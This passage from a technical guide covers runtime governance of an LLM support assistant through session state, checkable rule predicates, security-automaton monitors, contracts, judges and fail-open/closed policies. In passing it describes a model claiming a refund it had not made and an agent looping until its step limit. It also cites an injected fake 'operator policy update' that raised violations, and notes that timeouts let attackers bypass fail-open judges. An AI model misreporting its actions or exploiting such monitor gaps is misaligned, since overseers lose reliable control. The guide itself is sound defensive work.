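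Chat interfaces often let people edit an earlier message or ask for a different reply. A customer might therefore return to turn 12 after the retailer has paid a refund at turn 14. The layer should keep every fact about the outside world through such a rewind, including payments, identity checks and used approvals. Otherwise the customer could rewind past the first refund and request another without the first counting toward the total. The layer can recompute whatever depends only on the conversation, such as which order the customer is talking about.

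Each field also needs its own lifetime. Identity confirmation should lapse after a period without activity, since another person may pick up the same phone. Records of refunds and complaints have to outlast the session, or a new chat would reset the refund limit and cancel the complaint's deadline. The provider's copy of the conversation may expire before any of these fields. Anthropic's message threads expire after five minutes, so the layer should store enough to start a new request without them.

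The layer can also crash while it is saving. Wu and colleagues write the new state to a temporary file and then replace the old file with it, which prevents a half-written record. If the stored state of a dashboard is damaged, their system does not resume. For the retailer, a damaged record should stop all refunds until a person has checked the payment system.

### Telling the model what the record says

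The layer can use the record to block a wrong refund, but the model may still promise one. If the model gets the total wrong, it may tell a customer that 150 euros are on the way before the layer refuses its tool call. To avoid this, the layer can add a short block of state to every request: identity confirmed, 150 euros refunded, 50 euros still refundable without approval, one complaint open since turn 8.

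*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tests this kind of reminder with a benchmark called StateTrack-Bench. Each conversation begins with one lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then moves through related questions without repeating the rule. The benchmark checks a reply after 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12 turns. The reply passes only if it obeys the rule and does what the user has just asked. The paper calls the pass rate joint retention.

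Across seven models, joint retention ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the other five scored above 90%. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, the same pattern that Kruthof found with DriftBench. In a smaller but longer test, GPT-5.4 scored 96% at turn 12, 87.5% at turn 30 and 82.5% at turn 50, so an assistant in a 40-turn conversation may do worse than the models did in the 12-turn test.

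The ranking of the models is less reliable than the general pattern. GPT-5.4 was both a judge and one of the models tested, but two other judges produced the same ranking on a sample of 200. A larger problem is that GPT-5.4-mini's overall score is 98.4%, while its scores in the five categories average only 89%.

Zhu and Yuan's remedy, Structured State Anchoring, has three parts. It places a block of active rules before each turn, rewrites each rule as a condition that code or a judge can test, and checks the reply, allowing up to two retries. These were the results at turn 12:

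| Model | Joint retention without anchoring | With anchoring | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 78.4% | 2.1 times as long |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 99.2% | 1.3 times |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 98.4% | 1.4 times |

The largest gain, 24.4 points, came from one weak model, and the others had little room to improve. On average, the block of rules alone produced 62% of the improvement and added 13% to the token count. Rewriting the rules produced another 14%, and checking and retrying produced the remaining 24%. The block adds few enough tokens for the retailer to use it everywhere. Retries make customers wait, so the retailer might use them only for replies about refunds or identity.

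An outdated block can do harm. Zhu and Yuan ran 35 conversations in which the user withdrew or changed a rule. Models given only the conversation followed the old rule in one case. When the block still contained the old rule, they followed it in 26 cases (74.3%), and when the block was corrected, they followed it in none. The layer should therefore generate the block from the record immediately before each request. Older blocks remain in the conversation, and the layer cannot delete them on models that check earlier context, so each block should carry its turn number and an instruction to disregard earlier blocks.

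The same method can protect instructions that customers give during a chat. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list any lasting instructions and add the list after each summary. The lists kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. In test questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. The retailer could keep such a list for preferences, but never for permissions, because the list is drawn from messages that customers write.

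A block of state cannot replace the checks on tool calls. Chen re-inserted the rules word for word after every summary, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. They rose again to 17% when a recent message was disguised as a policy update from the operator, and labelling the rules as impossible to override only reduced this to 10%. The model receives both the genuine rule and the false update as text, but the payment check reads the record, which the false update does not affect.

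### When to remind the model, and of what

The content of a reminder seems to matter more than its timing. In their 1,200 conversations with simulated students, Leins and colleagues compared sending a reminder after every eight messages with sending one only when the judges' ratings had moved about 4.3 points from their starting level. Waiting for drift had no overall advantage, and it usually led to more reminders because the ratings crossed the threshold so often.

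The reminder's content made a much clearer difference. A fixed two-sentence reminder slowed the later decline by 22 to 27%, somewhat less than repeating the full persona did. The best version slowed it by 87%, using a second model that received the latest ratings for each of 18 symptoms and wrote a few sentences about which ones the student should show more or less. The judges scored the result on the same 18 ratings, so these instructions directly targeted what was being measured. Leins and colleagues also never tried them on a fixed schedule.

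The retailer can apply this without first building a drift detector. It can send the state block with every request and add a specific correction when a check finds a mistake. A correction such as "Your last reply promised a refund that still needs approval" is likely to work better than resending the refund policy.

### Notes that outlast the session

Some information only becomes useful in a later conversation. For example, ChatGPT stores safety notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them when a chat contains signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, which OpenAI does not specify, and uses them only when a later chat raises a serious safety concern.

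OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on scenarios that ran across several conversations. Safe responses rose by 52% in scenarios involving danger to other people and by 39% in those involving suicide or self-harm. As with its results for single conversations, OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the model responded safely. A 52% increase could mean a rise from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 91%.

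OpenAI also scored the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later chat. A company using the API would have to build its own version of these notes. For the retailer, it is better to carry over a reference number for an open complaint than a model's description of the customer.

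### The privacy cost

A session record is useful to both staff and attackers because it holds a customer's identity, payments and complaints in one place. The retailer can reduce the risk by storing less. The record needs to show that the customer passed the identity check at 14:02, but not the date of birth they gave. It needs a complaint's reference number, but the text can stay in the complaints system.

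Ding and colleagues warn that stored information can leak between users or sessions when a system does not enforce the information's scope. In a support assistant, a simple programming error could cause this, such as looking up a record only by browser session on a shared computer. The layer should require both the session and the confirmed customer number to match before it loads anything.

After the retailer deletes a fact, copies may survive in a summary, a log or a backup, and the provider may hold another. Anthropic's *Compaction* states that customers with a zero-data-retention agreement can use compaction without Anthropic storing the data after the response, and OpenAI offers a similar option for requests that switch storage off. Neither arrangement covers the retailer's own files, so the retailer needs to list every place it copies the state and set a deletion date for each.

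Anything in the state block is disclosed to the provider and may also reach the customer. The refund agent could list a customer's internal flags in its reply only because the flags were in its context. The retailer's block should therefore contain "refunds need staff approval" and leave out the fraud score behind the restriction.

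## Writing rules that can be checked

The retailer wrote its rules for people: "Refunds above 200 euros in total need a human's approval." The layer needs each rule as a predicate, a condition that is true or false for a given session state and proposed action.

### From a sentence to a predicate

The layer allows a proposed action if at least one of these conditions is true:

- the action is not a refund
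- the customer's refund total plus the new amount is at most 200 euros
- the record contains an unused approval for exactly this refund

Even this short predicate requires decisions that the original sentence left open. A loyal customer could exceed 200 euros in ordinary returns over ten years, so the retailer has to choose a period, say 30 days. It also has to decide whether delivery costs count and how to convert a refund in pounds. If the policy owner doesn't answer such questions, whoever writes the code will. Song (2026) warns in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that a coding assistant working from a prose document fills each gap with its own default, and that nobody reviews those defaults until one fails.

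Suppose the retailer also caps any single refund at 100 euros. A customer asks for three refunds in one session:

| Refund | Single refund at most 100? | Total before | Total after | Total at most 200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 euros | Yes | 0 | 80 | Yes |
| 70 euros | Yes | 80 | 150 | Yes |
| 60 euros | Yes | 150 | 210 | No, needs approval |

Only the smallest refund fails, because the limit on totals is a path-dependent rule, meaning that whether it allows an action depends on earlier actions. A check based only on the proposed refund would allow all 210 euros to be paid out.

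The predicate also has to handle missing facts. If the payment system times out, careless code may treat the missing total as zero and approve the third refund. Song's method gives each required fact one of four statuses: the lookup found a value, found nothing, failed, or returned something out of date. It never treats a failed lookup as zero. Whether "found nothing" means "no refunds" depends on how complete the source is, so the policy's owner has to decide that too. The retailer's system should hold the refund if the total is unknown.

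Song also gives each rule a permanent identifier and never reuses it, so a log entry from March still points to the rule that applied in March, even after the retailer has replaced that rule.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot work as checks, however carefully worded. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a violation. Such a monitor has information about what has happened so far, but not about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

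It can therefore enforce only safety properties, rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Every breach occurs at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. The refund limit is an example, because the breach occurs when the third refund goes out.

"Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, a rule that something good must happen at some point. If the customer has had no answer by turn 40, an answer at turn 41 would still satisfy the rule, so the monitor can never declare a breach. In a similar example from commerce, Schneider describes a monitor that can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may simply stop.

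The monitor also can't check rules about what someone can infer. Suppose the retailer wants no reply to reveal whether a customer has a fraud flag. A polite refusal reveals the flag if customers without one get a different reply, but a single transcript doesn't show what other customers get. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that has the desired effect, such as keeping the flag out of the model's context.

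Schneider describes monitors for safety properties as security automata, which have a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. The automaton checks each step before the program takes it, and if no permitted move matches, the program stops. Schneider's simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file and needs two states, "no file read" and "file read".

Drawing a separate state for every possible refund total would be absurd, so Schneider also writes automata with variables. For the refund limit, ignoring approvals, one variable is enough:

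- Start with total = 0.
- On a refund of x euros, if total + x ≤ 200, allow it and set total to total + x.
- Allow every step that is not a refund.

The 60-euro refund matches neither permitted move, so it cannot go ahead. The session state described in the previous section is a larger set of such variables.

The automaton protects the retailer only if its definition of "refund" covers every way of giving money back. If the retailer later adds a tool for goodwill credits, the assistant could exceed the limit without taking any step defined as a refund.

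### Turning "eventually" into a deadline

A deadline makes the complaint rule checkable. "Every complaint gets an answer or a handover within ten turns" is a safety property, because any breach occurs at a definite turn. But a customer who complains at turn 38 and closes the chat at turn 40 leaves before the deadline, so the retailer should set it at ten turns or the end of the session, whichever comes first.

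Deadlines in clock time are harder. Schneider points out that a monitor can stop a program from taking more steps but cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this exact by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- **After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.** A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until enough time has passed.
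- **Every request gets a delivery within three time units.** A monitor can detect a breach but cannot prevent it, because the breach occurs when the clock ticks and there is no action to refuse.

Even with a deadline in turns, the layer cannot enforce the rule by ending the chat. If it ended the chat at turn nine, the complaint would still be unanswered, which is itself a breach. *Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) describes monitors, called edit automata, that can terminate the program, suppress one action while letting the rest continue, or insert an action of their own. The retailer's layer could therefore create the handover itself when the deadline arrives.

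Insertion also helps with clock deadlines, but only if the layer controls the required action. For example, the layer can open a ticket within an hour of the customer's last message if the ticket system is working. When the promise is that an employee will reply within 24 hours, the layer can only send reminders and report a breach.

### Policies on Paths

Two frameworks from 2026 apply these ideas to language-model agents. In the first, known as Policies on Paths, Kaptein and colleagues write the policy function described earlier as follows, for each policy j:

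π<sub>j</sub>(A, P<sub>i</sub>, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

| Symbol | Meaning | For the third refund |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity, with its registered purpose, owner and tools | The support assistant |
| P<sub>i</sub> | The path, meaning all i steps so far, each with a type, an input and an output | Includes refunds of 80 and 70 euros |
| s* | The proposed next step, which has a type and an input but no output yet | Refund 60 euros |
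| Σ | Facts shared across all the organisation's agents | Refunds in the customer's other chats |
| π<sub>j</sub> | The probability that taking step s* breaks policy j | 1 |

The function has to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce every decision. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to return only 0 or 1, as the refund policy does, but others return values in between. One of their examples scores an external message by taking the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed and dividing it by the highest level on the scale. If that data is level 3 on a five-level scale, an email to someone outside the company would score 0.6.

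The framework combines the scores of all policies into one:

v<sub>i</sub> = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>)(1 − π<sub>3</sub>)…

If two policies return 0.6 and 0.2 and the others return 0, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The organisation chooses the scores at which a step goes ahead, waits for a person or stops.

Kaptein and colleagues describe the result as the probability of breaking at least one policy. That is correct only if the policies fail independently, and two policies that react to the same email do not. The combined score also grows with the number of policies, as Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. Ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a score of 0.40, so a step could trigger a block even if every policy gives it a low score.

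They also acknowledge that the scores in their implementation are ratings of seriousness, which nobody has yet compared with actual violation rates. A score of 0.6 does not mean that six in ten such emails break the rule. The framework includes a budget for the expected number of violations across all agents, but the retailer could not set it sensibly with uncalibrated scores. It can avoid the problem by allowing only scores of 0 or 1 for its important rules. A single 1 makes the combined score 1, whatever the other policies return.

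### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, starts from design by contract. The original paper withheld several formulas under a patent claim, since withdrawn. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the definitions in full. A contract has six parts:

C = (P, I<sub>hard</sub>, I<sub>soft</sub>, G<sub>hard</sub>, G<sub>soft</sub>, R)

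| Part | Meaning | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| P | Preconditions, which must hold when the session starts (not the path P<sub>i</sub> above) | The customer's refund history has loaded |
| I<sub>hard</sub> | Invariants that the agent may never break | No reply contains another customer's data |
| I<sub>soft</sub> | Invariants that the agent may break briefly | Replies use the customer's language; replies stay under 150 words |
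| G<sub>hard</sub> | Governance policies, which limit tools and spending, with no exceptions | The refund limit; no account lookup before the identity check |
| G<sub>soft</sub> | Governance policies that allow brief exceptions | At most three lookups per turn; no repeated lookup of the same order |
| R | Recovery, which assigns corrective actions to a broken soft rule | Rewrite the reply in the right language |

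At each turn t, the checker computes two compliance scores. C<sub>hard</sub>(t) is the share of hard rules that hold, and C<sub>soft</sub>(t) is the share of soft rules that hold. A turn meets the hard rules only if C<sub>hard</sub>(t) = 1.

Because models are unpredictable, the framework does not require perfection in every session. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" a contract over a session if, given that the preconditions hold, two statements are true:

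1. With probability at least p, C<sub>hard</sub>(t) = 1 at every turn.
2. With probability at least p, whenever C<sub>soft</sub>(t) falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k turns and before the session ends.

Here p is the required reliability, δ (delta) is the tolerated shortfall in the soft score, and k is the number of turns allowed for recovery. The retailer's example contract has three hard and four soft rules. With δ = 0.25 and k = 2, a five-turn session might go like this:

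| Turn | C<sub>hard</sub> | C<sub>soft</sub> | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/3 | 4/4 = 1 | All rules hold |
| 2 | 3/3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Within the tolerance |
| 3 | 3/3 | 2/4 = 0.5 | Must recover by turn 5 |
| 4 | 3/3 | 2/4 = 0.5 | Must recover by the end of the session |
| 5 | 3/3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Recovered |

This session meets both the soft and hard requirements. It would have failed the soft requirement if the soft score had still been 0.5 at turn 5. A hard score of 2/3 at any turn would have failed the hard requirement, and no later behaviour could have changed that result.

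One session is not enough to establish p, because p describes how often sessions succeed. The retailer has to choose p carefully, since at p = 0.95 an agent could break a hard rule in 500 of every 10,000 sessions and still satisfy the contract. The two requirements apply separately, so as few as 90% of sessions might meet both.

One soft rule is still broken at turn 5, and the tolerance would let it stay broken for the rest of a longer session without the score falling below 0.75. With 20 soft rules, the assistant could ignore five permanently. The retailer should therefore set a separate deadline for each soft rule it cares about.

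Bhardwaj tested the framework in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents with contracts complied with 88% to 100% of hard constraints. The checks also found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, but this comparison is weak because an agent without a contract has no way to detect them. The framework derives a drift score partly from compliance, and it relies on automatic recovery, which other researchers dispute.

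### Does a checker need the past?

The two frameworks appear to differ on whether evaluation requires history. Kaptein and colleagues argue that evaluating a policy often requires the whole path, while Bhardwaj and colleagues call their evaluator stateless, meaning that it can score any turn without the turns before it.

The contract's evaluator passes the third refund, of 60 euros, if the state contains only the current request, but rejects it, as a path policy would, if the state contains the running total of 150 euros. The contract definition applies each rule to a state and an action, and it does not prevent the state from containing a running total.

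Kaptein and colleagues reach the same arrangement from the opposite starting point. They say that, in practice, the policy engine should keep a small set of values, such as whether somebody has given approval, and update them after each step. These values contain everything each policy needs from earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues report that this works exactly for all eight of their example policies.

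If a rule's result depends on the past only through a summary that code can update one step at a time, then a check that reads the summary and the next action will always give the same result as a check that reads the whole path. The summary can be as large as the complete history, so in principle, storing the history in the state removes the difference between the two checks.

Somebody has to decide in advance what the summary contains. If the retailer introduces a rule against refunds to a bank account that changed during the session, it cannot enforce that rule from a summary that never tracked account changes. The retailer should therefore keep a log of every event as well, so that it can rebuild the summary when the rules change. Schneider notes that some summaries also keep growing. A ban on reusing discount codes requires a list of every code used so far, though over 40 turns that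 list will be short.

The wording of a rule also affects the scores. "The total is at most 200 euros or a person approved the excess" stays false on every turn after a breach, so the same breach is counted repeatedly. "This refund would take the total above 200 euros without approval" describes a single action, so the breach is counted once. The retailer needs the second wording to block refunds. The first is useful for finding breaches that happened elsewhere, such as in a phone call.

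A stateless evaluator therefore still depends on history, which the code that updates the state has to supply. If that code fails to record a refund, both frameworks will approve the next one by mistake.

### Rules about order

Many policies require one thing to happen before another. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, a system that expresses such policies in temporal logic. This notation adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next action") and U ("until"). One of their examples allows a refund only after a policy check:

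(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

In words, either no refund happens until a check has happened, or no refund ever happens. The second half is needed because "until" requires the check to happen at some point. Without the second half, a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours would fail the rule.

ContrAgent compiles each formula into an automaton that reads the session one action at a time. Each contract also separates an assumption about the agent's surroundings from a guarantee about the agent. If the retailer's login service doesn't supply a customer number, the report can show a failed assumption instead of a broken guarantee.

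Under a rule such as "every complaint eventually gets an answer", the contract stays pending after a complaint, because an answer may still come. At the end of the session, ContrAgent prompts the agent to deal with anything still pending and marks the contract as failed if the agent doesn't.

ContrAgent also checks whether all the rules can be obeyed together. For example, "refund every complaint at the next action" and "never refund before a person approves" each sound reasonable, but an agent can't obey both if a complaint arrives before any approval. An automatic check is useful when the retailer has a hundred rules rather than five, which it could check by reading them.

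Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, using the older model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

A newer model would probably fail fewer permitted tasks when the procedure is in its prompt. The benchmark also suits checks written in code, because its procedures mostly concern tool calls and numbers.

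When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench sessions from 23 models, their rules caught about 75% of the unsafe sessions. Correcting every error in the most influential predicate would have raised this by only 0.3 percentage points. The rules did not cover the remaining cases. The retailer is therefore likely to gain more from looking for missing rules than from refining the ones it has.

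Frequent violations of a trivial rule can also hide violations of important ones. On another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed no task correctly in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Almost all of its successful runs broke the same rule, a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its score rose from zero to between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain. The retailer should count violations of each rule separately, so that a total made up mostly of overlong replies doesn't hide an unapproved refund.

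The small rule language AgentSpec is simpler. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and an action to take. For the refund limit, the trigger is a call to the refund tool, the condition is a total above 200 euros without approval, and the action is to ask a member of staff. Ordinary code in this form is enough for the retailer's five rules. Temporal logic becomes worthwhile when there are many rules about the order of actions.

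### Rules that need judgement

Code can check whether a refund is within the limit because the payment system supplies the amounts. Reliably deciding whether a message like "I've written about this kettle three times now" is a complaint takes a model judge or a classifier, which is a smaller model trained to sort text into fixed categories.

A judge may give different answers to the same question, which seems to conflict with Kaptein and colleagues' requirement that policies be deterministic. They resolve this by treating the judge's answer as another step on the path. The layer records "judge found a complaint at turn 8", and ordinary code counts ten turns from there. An auditor can then reproduce everything that followed from the judge's answer, even if they can't reproduce the answer itself.

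Song similarly splits each verdict into code checks and model-graded questions, and a session must pass both. A judge that cannot decide returns "indeterminate", which counts as a failure for safety rules. For quality rules, Song excludes these cases from the pass rate and reports them separately.

The retailer can often reduce the judge's work by changing the rule. To check that the assistant says it is an AI when asked, a judge has to recognise the question in every possible wording. If the chat window always displays "You are talking to an AI assistant", code can verify the label, and the judge only has to catch replies that deny it. Rewritten this way, the retailer's rules look like this:

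| Subject | Checkable rule | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No account lookup unless the identity status is "confirmed" | Code |
| Other customers' data | Every lookup uses the confirmed customer's number | Code |
| Refunds | No refund takes the 30-day total above 200 euros without a matching approval | Code |
| Being an AI | The label is always on screen, and no reply denies it | Code for the label, a judge for denials |
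| Complaints | An answer or handover within ten turns or by the end of the session | A judge recognises complaints and answers; code keeps the deadline and records handovers |

### A rule that comes from a statute

Laws can also supply rules for a governance layer. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, regulates companies that run companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. As enacted, the law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it does not apply to the retailer's assistant.

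An operator that knows a user is a minor must, by default, show a clear and conspicuous reminder at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The reminder must tell the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. The three-hour requirement does not apply to adults. For users in general, the law requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. A company should check for later amendments before coding these rules.

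Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a standard form for turning legal obligations into runtime checks. Applied to the reminder, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Senate Bill 243, duties towards known minors |
| Class | Hard |
| Predicate | For a known minor in a continuing interaction, at most three hours have passed since the start or the last reminder |
| Where to check | Before each reply, and on a timer |
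| Response | Show the reminder |

The reminder is due after three hours of clock time, so the layer has to insert it and cannot meet the deadline by blocking replies. The layer needs a timer because, if a user wrote after 2 hours 50 minutes and next after 3 hours 20 minutes, a layer that acted only on messages would be 20 minutes late. The company should use a fixed text in a fixed place on the screen. A lawyer can then decide once whether the reminder is clear and conspicuous, and code can confirm each time that it appeared.

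If the company doesn't have every user's age, it can show the reminder to everyone. Schneider observes that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one, although it may interfere with acceptable behaviour. Here the only drawback is that adults see a reminder they don't need.

The word "continuing" is harder to turn into code. If the company restarts the clock after every ten-minute pause, a teenager could chat all evening without a reminder, and the log would show no violations. Besanson warns that when a predicate misses harmful cases, the system is "auditable against the wrong specification". Unless its lawyers advise otherwise, the company should keep the clock running through short pauses.

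## Checking each turn and acting on the result

Once the retailer has a session record and checkable rules, the layer can check each turn as it happens. At turn 20 of the running example, the retailer has already refunded 150 euros for a jacket, and the customer writes: "The boots don't fit either. Can I have my 150 euros back?"

### One turn, step by step

1. The layer loads the session state, which contains a confirmed identity, 150 euros in refunds and no approvals.
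2. It checks the input. Code masks any card number, and a classifier looks for complaints and planted instructions.
3. It calls the model, sending the conversation, a fresh block of state and only the tools that the state permits.
4. The model asks to refund 150 euros and writes "I've refunded the boots" in the same response. Nobody has paid anything yet, so the layer does not show the customer that sentence.
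5. The layer checks the tool call. The total would be 300 euros and there is no approval, so it holds the call, asks a member of staff and tells the model that the refund is waiting.
6. The model writes a new reply, explaining that a colleague has to approve the refund. This agrees with the record, so the layer sends it.
7. When the approval arrives, the layer checks the rules again, because another chat may have changed the total. It then runs the refund and waits for the payment system to confirm it.
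8. It saves the new state and completes the log entry.

In pseudocode, the main loop looks like this:

```
handle_turn(session, message):
    state = load_state(session)
    message = mask_card_numbers(message)
    add_precautions(state, check_input(message))
    history.add(message)
    retries = 0

    repeat at most 8 times:
        draft = call_model(history, state_block(state),
                           permitted_tools(state))

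        if draft contains tool calls:
            for each call in draft:
                history.add(call, run_checked(call, state))
            continue            # do not show text sent with a call

        verdict = check_reply(draft.text, state)
        if verdict is "pass":
            return save_log_and_send(draft.text, state)
        if retries == 2:
            leave the loop
        retries = retries + 1
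        history.add_correction(verdict.reason)

    open_handover(state)
    return save_log_and_send("A colleague will take over.", state)
```

Every tool call goes through a second function:

```
run_checked(call, state):
    while holding the lock on the customer's record:
        reload refunds and approvals
        verdict = strictest verdict of all rules on (call, state)
        log(call, state, verdict)
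        if verdict is "deny":
            return "refused", with the reason
        if verdict is "review":
            if no unused approval matches fingerprint(call):
                hold(call) and ask_staff(call)
                return "waiting for approval"
            mark the approval as used
        entry = save_pending(call)

    result = run(call, reference = entry.id, limit = 5 seconds)
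    if there is no result:
        result = look_up(entry.id)      # paid, failed or unknown
    save_result(entry, result)
    return result
```

When a staff member approves a held refund, the layer passes the same call to `run_checked` again. The fingerprint ensures the approval covers only that exact call.

Several rules may apply to the same call, so the function uses the strictest verdict. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) defines this way of combining verdicts for a framework called AgentBound. Each authority permits an action, denies it or sends it for review. A single denial blocks the action, and all conditions the authorities attach apply. A person's approval satisfies a review but cannot override a denial. Staff can therefore release a refund above 200 euros, but not one for a customer who has failed the identity check.

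The limit of eight model calls prevents endless loops. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the agent built a working dashboard and then kept rebuilding it until it reached its 30-step limit. Their system also stops a repeated call unless something relevant has changed since the last one.

The layer has to verify results because a tool can fail without a clear error. *AI Harness* (2026) shows formally that if a system cannot verify what a tool did, its only safe choice after an ambiguous result is to wait. The lookup by reference lets the retailer continue. If the payment system still returns no answer, the refund stays "unknown".

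### Streaming, timeouts and broken checks

Many chat applications stream replies, showing each word as the model produces it. This makes the assistant seem faster, but the layer cannot take back a sentence the customer has already read. Holding the whole reply until the checks finish is safest. A compromise is to check and release one sentence at a time, which works for card numbers but can miss a false promise that spans two sentences.

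The retailer can choose turn by turn how the layer releases replies. If the assistant has looked up account data or requested a refund, the layer holds the full reply until it passes the checks. For a question about opening hours, the layer can release each sentence as it passes. Tool calls can also stream, but the layer should wait for the complete arguments before checking them. If the connection breaks before they all arrive, the layer should discard the call.

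Every check also needs a time limit and a policy for what happens when the check breaks. A check that fails closed stops the action, and one that fails open lets it continue. Wu and colleagues choose by what the failure would remove. In their system, approval checks and state saving fail closed, because work without them would be unsafe or unrecoverable. The audit log fails open, so a failed write to it does not stop a harmless lookup. The retailer could use these settings:

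| What breaks | Policy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Refund or identity check | Closed | The action waits for staff |
| Saving a refund entry | Closed | No payment goes out |
| Classifier on customer messages | Open | The chat continues, and the layer checks the message later |
| Judge on a reply about refunds | Closed | The customer sees a fixed message |
| Judge on any other reply | Open | The customer sees the reply, and the layer checks it later |
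| Log of response times | Open | The layer stores the entry locally and retries |

The classifier can fail open because code still protects refunds and account data. If the classifier were the only protection against a serious harm, it would have to fail closed.

A broken check also affects the compliance rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues record such cases as "unevaluated" and leave them out of the rate. Suppose a judge times out on 50 of 1,000 replies and finds 10 violations in the other 950. The violation rate is about 1.1%. Counting the timeouts as violations would raise it to 6%, and counting them as compliant would lower it to 1%. The retailer should report the number of timeouts separately, because an attacker who can make the judge time out can avoid the check wherever the judge fails open.

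Retrying a model call is usually safe, because the model's output is only a proposal until the layer acts on it. Wu and colleagues distinguish outages in outside services from agent failures. Their system does not retry even a harmless lookup when the service denies permission, because retrying would not help.

### Code, classifiers and model judges

The layer can use ordinary code, a classifier or a model judge for each check. The times below are illustrative:

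| Checker | Time per check | Best suited to | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 ms | Amounts, statuses, order of events, exact text | Misses cases its author left out |
| Classifier | 60 ms | Fixed categories with many wordings, such as complaints | Misreads unfamiliar wording or languages |
| Model judge | 900 ms, plus a fee for each call | Claims in a reply, or meaning spread over several messages | Gives different answers on repeat runs; text in the conversation can mislead it |

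Checks written in code are fast enough to run on every turn. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, evaluating a contract takes under 10 ms per action, for fewer than 100 rules and 50 types of action. In Wu and colleagues' tests, calls to the model took more than 97% of the running time, so adding judges and retries will slow an application far more than adding rules in code.

A check written in code gives the same result every time, but that result can be wrong, or the check may never run. Microsoft describes a banking agent with a well-tested authorisation check for deposit accounts. Developers later added loan, brokerage and client-record services that never called the check. Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, a tool that generates test conversations from a general requirement. The goodwill-credit tool described earlier would leave a similar gap if it bypassed `run_checked`.

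A mismatch in field names can also disable a rule. In an early version of Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, one part stored results in nested fields and another in a flat list, so the same rule on personal data worked when the software enforced it but evaluated to false, without raising an error, when the software measured compliance. A missing field should therefore produce an error rather than a default value.

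Judges handle meaning better than code does, but they can block too much. In Xiao and colleagues' customer-service tests, the judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as code did, but the agent completed far fewer permitted tasks with the judge than with code. The retailer should use a judge only where code can't decide.

### What false alarms and delays add up to

A small false-alarm rate becomes large over a long session. If a check wrongly fires on 1% of turns and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 turns is:

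1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.33

About a third of normal conversations would trigger an alarm. With three independent checks at the same rate, 70% would. To keep false alarms to 1% of conversations with one check, the retailer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.025% per turn, or one in 4,000.

False alarms on real turns are not independent. A classifier confused by a customer's dialect may fire five times in that chat and never in the next. Fewer sessions then have a false alarm, but the average stays at 0.4 per session, and the same customers get most of them.

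For delays, suppose the layer runs a 2 ms code check and a 60 ms classifier on every turn, and a 900 ms judge on a tenth of turns. The average added time is:

2 + 60 + 0.1 × 900 = 152 ms

Nine turns in ten take 62 ms longer and the tenth takes 962 ms longer, so no customer waits the average of 152 ms on any turn. The retailer should therefore look at the slowest turns as well as the average.

Using the judge selectively also reduces false alarms. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn has about a 4% chance of raising a false alarm in a session if it checks four turns instead of all 40. But it misses any violation in the other 36, so the retailer should have it check the riskiest turns, such as those in which the assistant mentions a refund.

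### Using the same model as a judge

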